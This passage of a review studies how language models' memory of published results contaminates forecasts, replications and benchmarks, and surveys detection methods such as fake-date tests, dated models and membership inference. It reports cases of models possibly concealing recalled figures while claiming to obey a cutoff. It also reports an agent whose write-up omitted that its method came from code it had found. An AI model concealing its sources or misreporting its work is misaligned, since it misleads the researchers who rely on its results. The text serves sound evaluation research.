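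A simulated forecaster also has to know which figures had been published by a given day. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the team asked the model for the latest available release of 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the model's answers for at least one indicator cited a figure that was still unpublished, though no single indicator had this problem on more than 7% of days. Some of the mistakes were reasonable. For example, the model assumed that the unemployment figures for December 2014 had come out on time, but they came out on 9 January, a week later than usual.

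### Keeping the data and changing the date

The tests in the previous section showed that telling a model to ignore later information is unreliable in practice. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that such an instruction can't work even in principle, because no wording lets us tell how a model that knows the outcome produced its forecast. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may be a real error or an imitation of someone who didn't know the outcome.

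Their own experiment illustrates this. They told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for GDP growth up to 2023. When the instruction appeared only in the system message, which sets general rules for a conversation, the average error after 2010 was 0.05 points, smaller than for the earlier years. When the question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was off by 0.59 points on the rest. The second result could have come from a model that followed the instruction or from one that concealed figures it recalled.

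By this argument, a researcher can't recover the forecast an ignorant model would have made, but can still catch a model breaking the instruction. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) does this with pairs of prompts. One prompt forbids any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, gives the date as 15 May 2005, lists the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), GDP growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and asks for the interest rate a year later. The other prompt has the same figures and the same ban but gives the date as 15 February 2030. If the model uses only the figures and what it knew up to 2002, the date should not change the forecast.

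One reply shows why the comparison is necessary. Kimi-K2 Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006, and the actual rate was 5% on the date in question. Its explanation was that the Fed had often raised rates by a quarter of a point per meeting in the 1990s, and that eight such rises would add two points. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer or recalled it.

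Eliseev and Seleznev repeated the exercise for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and for three variables: the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth. They collected 100 forecasts with each prompt and tested whether the two sets had the same distribution. The test found a difference for Kimi-K2, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1.

They also failed a second version, in which the ban on later knowledge starts on the real forecast date instead of three years earlier. This version also detects what the team calls context bias. A model asked about May 2005 may legitimately use background on that spring's policy debates, but it will have no such background when it forecasts from a date after its release. Its past accuracy would overstate its future accuracy even if it never used knowledge of the outcomes.

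A model could fail the first test without using later knowledge, for example by treating February forecasts differently from May ones, or by assuming that the world of 2030 must have changed. To check, the team moved the ban to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts shifted somewhat, but generally less than they did between real and fake dates. A model could also pass while using later knowledge in both forecasts. And with 100 forecasts per prompt, the test can detect shifts too small to matter. Reporting whether the forecasts with the real date were closer to what happened would be more informative, since memory of the outcome should bring them closer to it.

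### Reading old text with hindsight

Economists usually want a model to interpret a text, not to produce the GDP figure. In an early example, *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, Bybee (2023) gave GPT-3.5 *Wall Street Journal* articles and asked whether each would raise or lower variables such as GDP and consumer prices. The combined answers resembled surveys of professional forecasters and investors. Bybee found that this was also true for articles published after the model's training period, so the resemblance did not come only from memory.

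Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. An analyst counting the words in a 2007 article about housing would give the same answer, but one judging whether the article is optimistic could change their answer, because a reader who knows about the 2008 crash may see warnings that readers missed at the time. A model that has learned about the crash can have this problem even if it never saw the article.

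Removing the date from a text may not stop a model from working out when it was written. When GPT-4o was given about nine front-page headlines from a single day's *Wall Street Journal*, it named the right year 98.5% of the time and the exact date 47% of the time. For headlines from after its training cutoff, those rates fell to 29% and 8%. A statement from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, usually describes recent economic conditions, so it would probably be just as easy to date. Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching to the Test* that some models were worse at classifying passages from the committee's minutes when the minutes were new to them.

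### Readers that cannot know the outcome

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), the most thorough study of this problem, uses 429 FOMC documents (221 statements and 208 sets of minutes) from 2000 to 2026. It compares seven modern open models with dated models, which were trained only on text from before a fixed date.

To build a family of dated models, developers sort text by date, train on everything up to the end of one year, save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and then produce another for the next year. StoriesLM continues training each checkpoint on the following year's news, starting in 1900. DatedGPT has twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and ChronoGPT has 26, covering 1999 to 2024. The method depends on correct dates, but the dates are often wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues found 28 files in their own collection that listed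 minutes under a date up to 66 days before the Fed published them.

Dated models are also small, because reliably dated text is limited and training a new model for every year is expensive. The ChronoGPT models have about 1.55 billion parameters. Eliseev and Seleznev describe such models as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones.

Arunkumar and colleagues combined the ChronoGPT checkpoints into what they call a gated reader. Each document goes to the checkpoint whose training text ends in the previous December, so a statement from March 2021 goes to the one trained on text through the end of 2020. That checkpoint cannot recall inflation figures for 2022, but it also lacks news from the first months of 2021. This gap, which is almost a year for documents published in December, puts the gated reader at a slight disadvantage.

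The modern models were Mistral-7B, two versions of OLMo-2 and four of Qwen2.5. For OLMo-2, the team could search the pretraining data for distinctive 14-word passages from each document. They found 68% of the documents published up to 2021 and none of those from 2023 onwards. They nearly always found statements, but found minutes much less often. The team also tried Min-K% scores, which are meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, but these mostly reflected a document's age and type.

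### What a date alone can retrieve

To measure how well the model remembered outcomes, the team asked it whether the first official estimate of GDP growth was above or below 2% for each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. Each prompt named the quarter but included no document or data. Lookahead Propensity, the measure that Gao and colleagues used for share prices, is based on a similar query.

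The team scored the answers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model rates "above" as more likely for a random quarter with growth above 2% than for a random quarter without, with ties counting as half. If a model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.6 to two quarters with growth above 2%, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two without, it orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

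A model that knows none of the outcomes can still score well above 0.5. Suppose one decade had seven strong quarters and three weak ones, and the next had three strong and seven weak. A model that simply rates every quarter of the first decade above every quarter of the second will get 49 of the 100 strong–weak pairs right and 9 wrong, with 42 ties. Its AUC is

0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70.

If the model had guessed the opposite about the two decades, it would have scored 0.30. Strong and weak quarters come in runs, so a vague association with certain years can look like memory.

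| Reader | Outcomes it could have learned | AUC | Margin over the gated reader | Margin over ChronoGPT-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, gated | None | 0.48 | – | −0.15 |
| ChronoGPT, cutoff 2011 | Up to 2011 | 0.64 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| ChronoGPT, cutoff 2024 | Nearly all | 0.64 | +0.15 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nearly all | 0.66 | +0.17 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Nearly all | 0.76 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
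| Qwen2.5-7B | Nearly all | 0.79 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Nearly all | 0.79 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Nearly all | 0.78 | +0.30 | +0.14 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Nearly all | 0.75 | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | Nearly all | 0.83 | +0.35 | +0.19 |

Arunkumar and colleagues take 0.64 as roughly the highest score a reader can reach without memory. That score may partly reflect memory, because the 2011 checkpoint could have learned the outcomes of 47 of the 100 quarters. It scored 0.59 on the other 53. Two later checkpoints scored 0.66 and 0.70 on quarters whose outcomes they could not have learned, although there were only 37 and 21 of those. All of these scores are above 0.5, so 0.5 is too low a benchmark.

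The same point is clearer in a second set of questions, in which the team gave the date of an interest-rate change and asked whether the Fed had raised or lowered the rate. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.95, which on its own would suggest near-perfect recall. But a gated reader built from DatedGPT, which could not have known the answers, scored 0.79 on the 31 changes it covered. The team could not explain the reader's score and drew no conclusion from these questions.

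On the GDP questions, six of the seven modern models beat the gated reader by a statistically significant margin after correction for seven comparisons. They probably relied on memory, since the prompt contained no evidence and so gave a more capable model little to reason from. Their memory seems fairly coarse, though. They could tell strong years from weak ones, but the data had too few years with both strong and weak quarters to show whether they remembered individual quarters.

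The comparison with ChronoGPT-2024 is less clear. This small model could also have learned nearly all the outcomes, so the comparison tests whether the modern models remember more. Four of the seven modern models did significantly better than ChronoGPT-2024 before the correction, but none did after it. ChronoGPT-2024 may not remember any outcomes, since its margin over the gated reader was not significant.

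### Whether the memory improves the forecast

Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether such memories improve forecasts. They had each model answer questions about the FOMC documents, such as whether the text describes the risk of rising inflation as high or low. They fed the answers into a nowcaster, a statistical model that estimates growth in the current quarter before the official figure appears. The nowcaster also used eleven monthly indicators as published at the time. The test covered 150 monthly estimates for 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024 and left out the two most extreme quarters of 2020.

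The gain from later knowledge, which the team calls the lookahead premium, is the percentage by which a modern model's answers reduce the nowcaster's error compared with the gated reader's:

premium = 100 × (1 − error with the modern model / error with the gated reader).

The error was 1.895 points with Qwen2.5-14B and 1.962 with the gated reader, a premium of 3.4%. Premiums for the modern models ranged from −0.9% to that 3.4%, and none differed significantly from zero. But the test could reliably detect only premiums of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 5%.

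The estimates depended heavily on two unusual years, 2020 and 2021. Every premium was negative without 2021, and none was negative without 2020. Memory of 2021 can't explain the swing, because the ChronoGPT checkpoint whose training data ended in 2011 also did worse than the gated reader when that year was left out.

A more basic reason to expect little from this test is that the nowcaster's GDP estimates were no better than the average of past growth, and no model's reading of the documents made them significantly better. If a model's answers about a statement contain no useful information about growth, they are also unlikely to convey what the model remembers about it. Later knowledge did not improve the estimates for consumer prices either, where the nowcaster was much more accurate. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when researchers ask a model directly for a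 forecast, since the model can then put a remembered figure straight into its answer.

### When the memory is wrong

Memory can also make forecasts worse. Crane and colleagues suggest this is one reason Sonnet 3.5's forecasts for past quarters were only modestly better than those of professional forecasters. The model had later information, but it imprecisely recalled both that information and the figures it needed as a starting point.

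Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, used questions from the prediction market Polymarket to study the effect of false memories. They asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to recall the outcomes of 1,300 past questions and to forecast others. For each forecast, they looked at how well the model had recalled the outcomes of the ten most similar past questions.

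Forecasts were worst where the model had recalled the wrong outcomes for similar questions. If it had recalled the wrong outcome for all ten similar questions, its Brier score was about 0.20 higher (worse) than if it had recalled all ten outcomes correctly but with some wrong details. If it had recalled nothing about any of them, its score was about 0.07 higher than that same baseline. Recalling the details correctly as well as the outcomes made no clear difference.

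Bhaskara and colleagues describe the wrong memories as confident, but they counted any wrong outcome, and the models tended to be less confident in wrong outcomes than in correct ones. The study is also observational, so a model may have false memories and make bad forecasts in the same subject because the subject is difficult or the training text was poor. The study didn't look at official statistics specifically, but a recalled GDP figure halfway between the first release and the revision is the same kind of false memory, and a model that starts from it may do worse than one that retrieves the data.

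### Estimates made before the release

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, rule out recall with LiveMacroEval, which collects estimates of 16 US indicators before their official release. AI agents with web search estimate each indicator every hour, from the last week of the month it covers until the agency publishes the figure. The team ran four agents, based on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, for six months.

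To combine such different indicators, the team weighted mistakes by how much each indicator usually moves share prices. When a figure differs from the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, share prices tend to react within minutes. The team used past data to translate each agent's disagreement with the consensus into a predicted price movement, and compared it with the actual one. If E is the sum of squared errors in these predictions, then

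score = (E of the consensus − E of the agent) / (E of the consensus + E of the agent).

An agent that predicts the movements perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than the consensus scores 0. The GPT-5 agent, the best of the four, did about as well as the consensus, although results varied widely between indicators.

An agent that looked up the consensus and repeated it would also tie. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying from the Bloomberg survey or the Federal Reserve banks' own estimates and found no evidence of it. The agents were able to find published numbers, since their estimates jumped to the official figure when the team let them continue for five days after a release.

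Backtests may be a poor guide to such live results. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatMacro* that when ChatGPT was told to ignore later information, its inflation forecasts for past dates were about as accurate as standard benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. Memory of the outcomes could explain the difference. So could context bias, since a model knows much more about the background to old inflation figures than to new ones. The agents in LiveMacroEval may have avoided context bias by searching the web.

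Live tests take a long time to produce precise answers. Sixteen mostly monthly indicators yield only about a hundred releases in six months, and the score depends mainly on the releases that move share prices the most. Arunkumar and colleagues could not reliably detect a difference of 8% with 150 estimates over 13 years, so six months is too short to tell a real tie from a modest lead for either side.

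## What the detection methods can and cannot establish

The tests for recall in the cases above check four different things: whether the text was in the training corpus, whether the model can reproduce it, whether the model has learned the published estimate, and whether having learned it changed the estimate the model reported. Only the last settles whether an estimate was a measurement. A model may have learned nothing from a paper in its corpus that reports d = 0.5, and a model that can state the 0.5 on request may still analyse new data and report 0.1. A negative result on one of the first three doesn't rule out recall either, since a model can learn the 0.5 from a news story without being trained on the paper.

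### Searching the corpus

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for text from a model's answer. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) does this with SimpleTrace, which builds on infini-gram, an index that can find any phrase among trillions of tokens. Starting at each position in the answer, SimpleTrace finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the few runs with the rarest words and retrieves documents that contain them. Indexing Olmo 3's pretraining data took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

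An exact match proves that those words were in the corpus. But a search for a number such as "0.43" would match many unrelated documents, so the researcher has to search for a distinctive phrase. Headline estimates mostly recur in paraphrase, which a search for exact wording misses.

### Extracting the text

The completion tests on bills and headlines are examples of extraction, in which a tester gives the model the start of a document (the prefix) and checks whether it produces the next part (the suffix). In the exact version, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the test succeeds only if the output matches the suffix word for word. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) instead calculate how likely the model is to produce the suffix when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

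The two versions can disagree. Suppose a suffix has 50 tokens. The model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.98, but at one position it gives the right word 0.40 and a synonym 0.50. The exact test always fails, because the model always picks the synonym. The probability of producing the whole suffix in one random attempt is

0.40 × 0.98⁴⁹ = 0.15,

so the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 96%. A researcher who relied on the exact test would conclude that the model had not memorised the passage.

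The probabilistic version needs a cut-off for what counts as memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts an extraction as successful if the probability reaches a chosen minimum. It also notes that such tests work better on models that continue a text than on chatbots, which tend to reply to it. This is another reason why a chatbot's failure to continue an abstract is weak evidence that it hasn't memorised it.

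Extraction tests also provide little evidence about ordinary use. When Barmina and colleagues prompted three open models with the start of a training document, the longest run copied from the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens. When the prompts were natural sentences that were not in that data, the average was 13 to 18 tokens, which is still more than enough to state an effect size.

### Scoring a text by its least likely words

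The best-known method of membership inference, which looks for traces of a text in a model's token probabilities, is Min-K% Prob, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It rests on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model finds very surprising, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The score is the average log probability of the least likely k% of tokens:

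Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where the sum covers only those tokens and E is their number. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best.

Take a sentence of ten tokens, with invented probabilities from a model that has never seen it and from one that has:

| Token | The | programme | raised | school | enrolment | by | 12 | percentage | points | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
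| Never seen | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Seen | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

With k = 20, the score is the average log-probability of the two least likely of the ten tokens. For the model that has never seen the sentence, these are "12" and "programme", and the score is (ln 0.02 + ln 0.10)/2 = −3.11. For the other model, "school" replaces "12", and the score is (ln 0.10 + ln 0.15)/2 = −2.10. This is higher by 1.01, whereas the average over all ten tokens is higher by only 0.27.

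The researcher still has to decide which scores indicate training data. If the lowest probabilities in an unseen sentence such as "The results are shown in the table below" were 0.15 and 0.20, it would score −1.75, higher than the sentence the model had seen. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data.

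### When the seen and unseen texts come from different periods

Shi and colleagues tested their method, Min-K%, on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built. It treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as seen by the models and pages about events from 2023 onwards as unseen. Min-K% achieved an average AUC of 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5.

But the seen and unseen texts also differ in age. Pages about events in 2023 mention new people, products and dates, and a model trained earlier will assign these low probability. A low score may therefore mean only that a text is recent.

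Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this problem is by sorting the WikiMIA pages without using a language model. A simple classifier based on the words in each page identified 94.7% of the older pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. At the same error rate, the best published membership method identified 43.2%. Just checking whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%. The same approach, using no language model, also beat the published methods on seven other datasets.

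Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues found that papers posted on arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to one conference.

A fair test draws the seen and unseen texts at random from the same source. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, did this with the Pile, a public dataset with separate training and test portions. They tried five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and none achieved an AUC above 0.6 on any source except computer code. On the Pile as a whole, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.52 with the largest model.

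Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Models usually see each text about once, among billions of others, so one text changes the probabilities very little. Unseen texts also share many phrases with seen ones. In biomedical papers outside the training portion, an average of 41% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training portion. Academic papers are full of standard phrases, so a social scientist checking whether a model had seen a particular article would face the same problem.

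Newer methods are often tested on the same kind of data. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses WikiMIA as one of its two benchmarks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) introduces a method that needs only a model's text output, so it works on commercial models. The paper acknowledges that its updated version of WikiMIA probably shares WikiMIA's time problem. A researcher who set a threshold by comparing papers from 2015 with papers published after the cutoff would repeat the mistake.

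### Adding context from the same dataset

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, look for signs that a model has seen a whole dataset. Their method, CoDeC, first records the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of one item. It then puts another item from the same dataset in front and measures the same tokens again. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra example usually helps by showing the style and format. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt the memorised sequence, so the probability tends to fall. The score is the share of items for which it falls:

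S = (1/N) × Σ 1[log probability with context < log probability without it].

If the probability falls for 85 of 100 items, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, either because the model has seen similar data or because the items are so varied that an extra example adds only noise.

CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. The unseen datasets were all published after the models' cutoffs, so differences in the texts' age could have contributed to the separation. But the team trained four models further on chosen datasets, and the scores rose above 90% each time. The texts were the same before and after, so their age can't explain the rise.

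The method scores a collection of texts, so it has limited use for checking a single published estimate. A hundred abstracts from one journal might get a middling score just because they cover a hundred topics. A high score can also come from training on similar data. After the team trained a model on part of the question set MMLU, the method gave a high score to MMLU questions the model had never seen.

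Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used CoDeC to check two sets of maths problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% on one and 28.2% on the other, compared with 14.9% and 1.3% for an older model whose training data was collected before either set existed. They conclude that models can solve much of the first set by recall. The scores don't show that, because CoDeC measures familiarity with the problems, not whether a model recalls the answers. They got better evidence from their next step, which was to redefine addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in the second set so that the memorised answers were wrong.

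### How reinforcement learning hides the traces

Most current models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model tries many answers to each question, and the training process rewards the correct ones. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) that this training can hide earlier contamination.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, and kept the other half for comparison. LiRA, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, distinguished the two halves with an AUC of 89.1%. A simpler method based on the average token probability reached 75.5%. The researchers then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on unrelated questions, and the AUC fell to 80.1% for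 LiRA and 61.3% for the simpler method. After longer reinforcement learning, the simpler method and another method, Min-K%, did little better than chance.

More than half of the benefit from the leaked questions remained, however. Before reinforcement learning, the contaminated model's average accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of a model with the same training but no leaked questions. After both models had reinforcement learning with clean questions, the gap was 5.0 points.

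Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much a single update can change the model. Membership methods work only if the model gives higher probabilities to its answers on leaked questions than on new ones. They argue that clipping reduces the influence of unusual correct answers, which are more common on new questions, so the model settles on its typical answers and its confidence on new questions approaches its confidence on leaked ones. When they removed clipping, the simpler method's AUC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

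Researchers also contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, in the final stage of training. One model's average accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, yet almost every detection method performed near chance because the model had also become more confident on the questions it had not seen.

The leak in these experiments occurred during later training on questions and answers, so the experiments don't show how reinforcement learning affects traces of a paper that appeared once in pretraining. But those traces are already faint, so a low membership score from a model with extensive reinforcement learning is poor evidence that the paper was absent.

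### Where the tests in the cases belong

The table groups the main tests used in the cases by the question each is used to answer. A false positive occurs when a test indicates exposure or recall that did not happen, and a false negative occurs when it misses exposure or recall that did.

| Question | Test and case | Access needed | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
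| Was it in the corpus? | Phrase search (central-bank documents) | Full training data | Stock phrases | Paraphrases |
| Was it in the corpus? | Min-K% (central-bank documents) | Token probabilities | Older or formulaic texts | Texts seen once |
| Was it in the corpus? | Perplexity against compression (neuroscience abstracts) | Token probabilities | Varied text that is easy to predict | Articles seen once |
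| Was it in the corpus? | CoDeC (maths problems) | Token probabilities | Similar or very varied data | A few leaked items in a new dataset |
| Can the model reproduce it? | Completing a text (bills, headlines) | Text output | Predictable endings | Knowledge without the exact wording |
| Does it know the answer? | Asking for the effect size (180 reanalysed studies) | Text output | Lucky guesses | Vague memories |
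| Does it know the answer? | Naming the study (anonymised files, economics findings) | Text output | Clues left in the material | Knowing a result but not its source |
| Does it know the answer? | Comparison with a published scale (senators) | Text output | Reputations that match the scale | Recalled scores mixed with other text |
| Does it know the answer? | Question with only a date (share prices, GDP growth) | Answer probabilities | Guesses based on the period | Memories that only the document prompts |
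| Did it change the result? | Replication data (180 reanalysed studies) | Text output and new data | New data that give the old value | Recall used only when the data are ambiguous |
| Did it change the result? | Tasks with missing data (published code) | Text output | Numbers found elsewhere in the files | A prompt that offers "No Data" as an answer |
| Did it change the result? | Older against newer items (labels, experiments) | Reliable dates | Newer items that are harder | Newer items that are easier or leaked early |
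| Did it change the result? | Corrected answers (dictionary senses) | Text output | The same mistake made independently | Errors that the reviewers missed |
| Did it change the result? | Link between recall and forecast accuracy (share prices) | Answer probabilities | Turbulent periods | Very heavy reliance on recall |
| Did it change the result? | Real against fake dates (interest rates) | Text output | Assumptions about the distant future | Later knowledge used with both dates |
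| Did it change the result? | Deliberate leak (reading times) | Ability to train the model | Heavier exposure than in real training | Larger models that memorise more |

Most tests for the last question compare situations that also differ in other ways. Deliberate exposure avoids this because the researcher decides what the model sees.

### Experiments that set exposure on purpose

For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. Nothing in a task indicates which answer is correct, so a model can do better than chance only if it learned the answer in training. Singh split the tasks in half and, for each model and programming language, trained two adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), one on the answers to each half. Every task therefore had one result with exposure to its answer and one without.

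Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points in Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The gains persisted when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when he changed the names and structure of the data (2.8 to 5.6 points). The size of these gains is weak evidence about ordinary leakage, because it depends on how strongly Singh applied the adapters and how often he repeated the answers. But the experiment shows that knowledge of an answer can change results even when the question looks different.

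In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer and jumped at around 100. The gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

The difference may come from what the models had to remember. Schaeffer and colleagues' tiny models had to write out whole solutions, while Singh's larger models only had to choose one of four values. A published effect size is also short, so a model seems more likely to recall it even after rewording.

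In the MATH experiment, the team estimated that a single copy of the test text in the training data made that text more predictable to almost all the models than any amount of training on clean data would have. The models still couldn't solve the problems, so a sensitive membership test could detect exposure that had no effect on the answers.

Larger models gained more from the same number of copies of the test. Continued pretraining on fresh text reduced this benefit, making the contaminated models worse at predicting the test. For the 93-million-parameter models, this happened with just one copy. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and harmed those that had seen more. The counts shouldn't be applied directly to commercial models, because the training runs were short. For the 344-million-parameter model, 100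 copies made up about 2% of the training data, far more than any study's share of a commercial corpus.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair also saw randomly chosen test questions between one and 256 times. On MMLU questions, the membership inference method Min-K% identified those seen once with an AUC of 0.55, those seen 16 times with 0.77, and those seen 64 or 256 times with 1.00. Because the questions were chosen at random, differences in date between seen and unseen questions can't explain these results. Membership inference therefore works, but mainly for texts the model has seen many times.

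Wei and colleagues propose that developers deliberately add some test questions to the training data, which they call spiking, and use them to learn how membership scores relate to exposure. They can then correct the model's score on each remaining question:

corrected score = P(contaminated) × P(correct without contamination) + (1 − P(contaminated)) × observed score.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly, which gives an observed score of 1. If there is a 90% chance that the question was in the training data, and the model would have had a 40% chance of answering correctly without seeing it, the corrected score is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. Ten spiked questions were enough to calibrate the membership scores, but estimating what the model would have answered without exposure took much more data.

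The correction produces the accuracy figure that matters, but only as an average, and only a developer who controls the training data can apply it. It also can't turn a recalled estimate into a measurement. A researcher who knows that the corrected accuracy is 46% still doesn't know what effect size the model would have found in a particular dataset.

### Comparing results across a cutoff

Researchers who can't control training usually rely on the model's training cutoff. They can test one model on items from before and after the cutoff, as in the studies of labels and reproductions, but the newer items may be harder or easier. Or they can give the same items to two models with different cutoffs, but the newer model is probably better at the task anyway.

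Combining the two comparisons helps, as it did with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on forecasting questions. Suppose model A could have seen a set of older studies, model B could not, and neither could have seen a set of newer ones. A matches the published estimate in 50% of the older studies and 35% of the newer ones, while B matches it in 40% and 35%. The estimated contribution of recall is (50 − 35) − (40 − 35) = 10 percentage points. This assumes that, without recall, A's advantage over B would be the same for both sets, which could be wrong if A is better at the kind of study that was common earlier.

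An average can also hide recall. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about methods that try to suppress memorised answers. If a method leaves half the questions too easy for the model and makes the other half too hard by the same amount, the average looks right even though the difficulty of every question is wrong. Similarly, recall could move some estimates towards the published values while a confused memory of another study moves others away, leaving the overall match rate unchanged.

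*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, shows how much a cutoff comparison can depend on other evidence. AI agents had to invent a new way of improving a language model after pretraining, and the benchmark was a recently published method called SDPO. The SDPO paper was not in the training data of either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, while Fable 5's achieved none.

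Before Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. Owen and Bye attribute that score mostly to memorisation, because the record of Astra's work showed that it had searched the code for "SDPO" and built its method from a partial version of it, although its write-up never mentioned SDPO. Without that record, the score could also have meant that Astra was better at inventing methods.

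Claude Fable 5.1 also showed signs of knowing the paper, but it tried SDPO, got poor results and abandoned it. Knowing the method was not enough, because the agent still had to make it work. The team also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still fell short of SDPO's published result. That experiment changes what the model knows without changing the model, which comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 cannot do. It is a less demanding test of recall for an invention than for an effect size, because a model that remembers an effect size can report it without making anything work.

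## Designing a study that recall cannot pass

The tests in the previous section check for recall after a model has answered. A researcher who plans ahead can often do better by choosing a question with no published answer or by changing the task so that the published answer is wrong.

### Choosing results the model cannot have read

The surest protection is to test the model on results that nobody had published when the developer trained it, as in the tests on unpublished experiments. The main drawback is a small sample. Li and colleagues point out that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest results to test them on. Comparing several models leaves even fewer, because each result must come after every model's cutoff. If a model matches 30% of 30 new studies, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about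 320 studies. An older model or a dated model can be tested on more results, but it will usually be less capable.

Confidential records can be more plentiful, but a researcher can leak them by putting them in a prompt. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that users may have exposed 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by submitting them through its chat interface and its API, which lets programs use the model. According to Stoltz and colleagues, OpenAI may train on ordinary ChatGPT users' prompts unless they opt out, but on API and enterprise customers' prompts only if they opt in. Researchers can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

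A researcher who wants to reanalyse a famous study from 2012 cannot use a new or private target, so they have to change the data.

### Changing the data so that the published answer is wrong

Take a published experiment with 200 treated people, 200 controls and an effect of d = 0.40. The researcher wants a copy of the data in which the effect is 0.10. Subtracting a constant from the treated group's scores, as in the first section's example, could give the change away if the scores come from a seven-point questionnaire, because no participant can score 4.7. Swapping treatment labels avoids this. If the researcher moves a randomly chosen share s of each group into the other, then on average

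new difference = (1 − 2s) × old difference.

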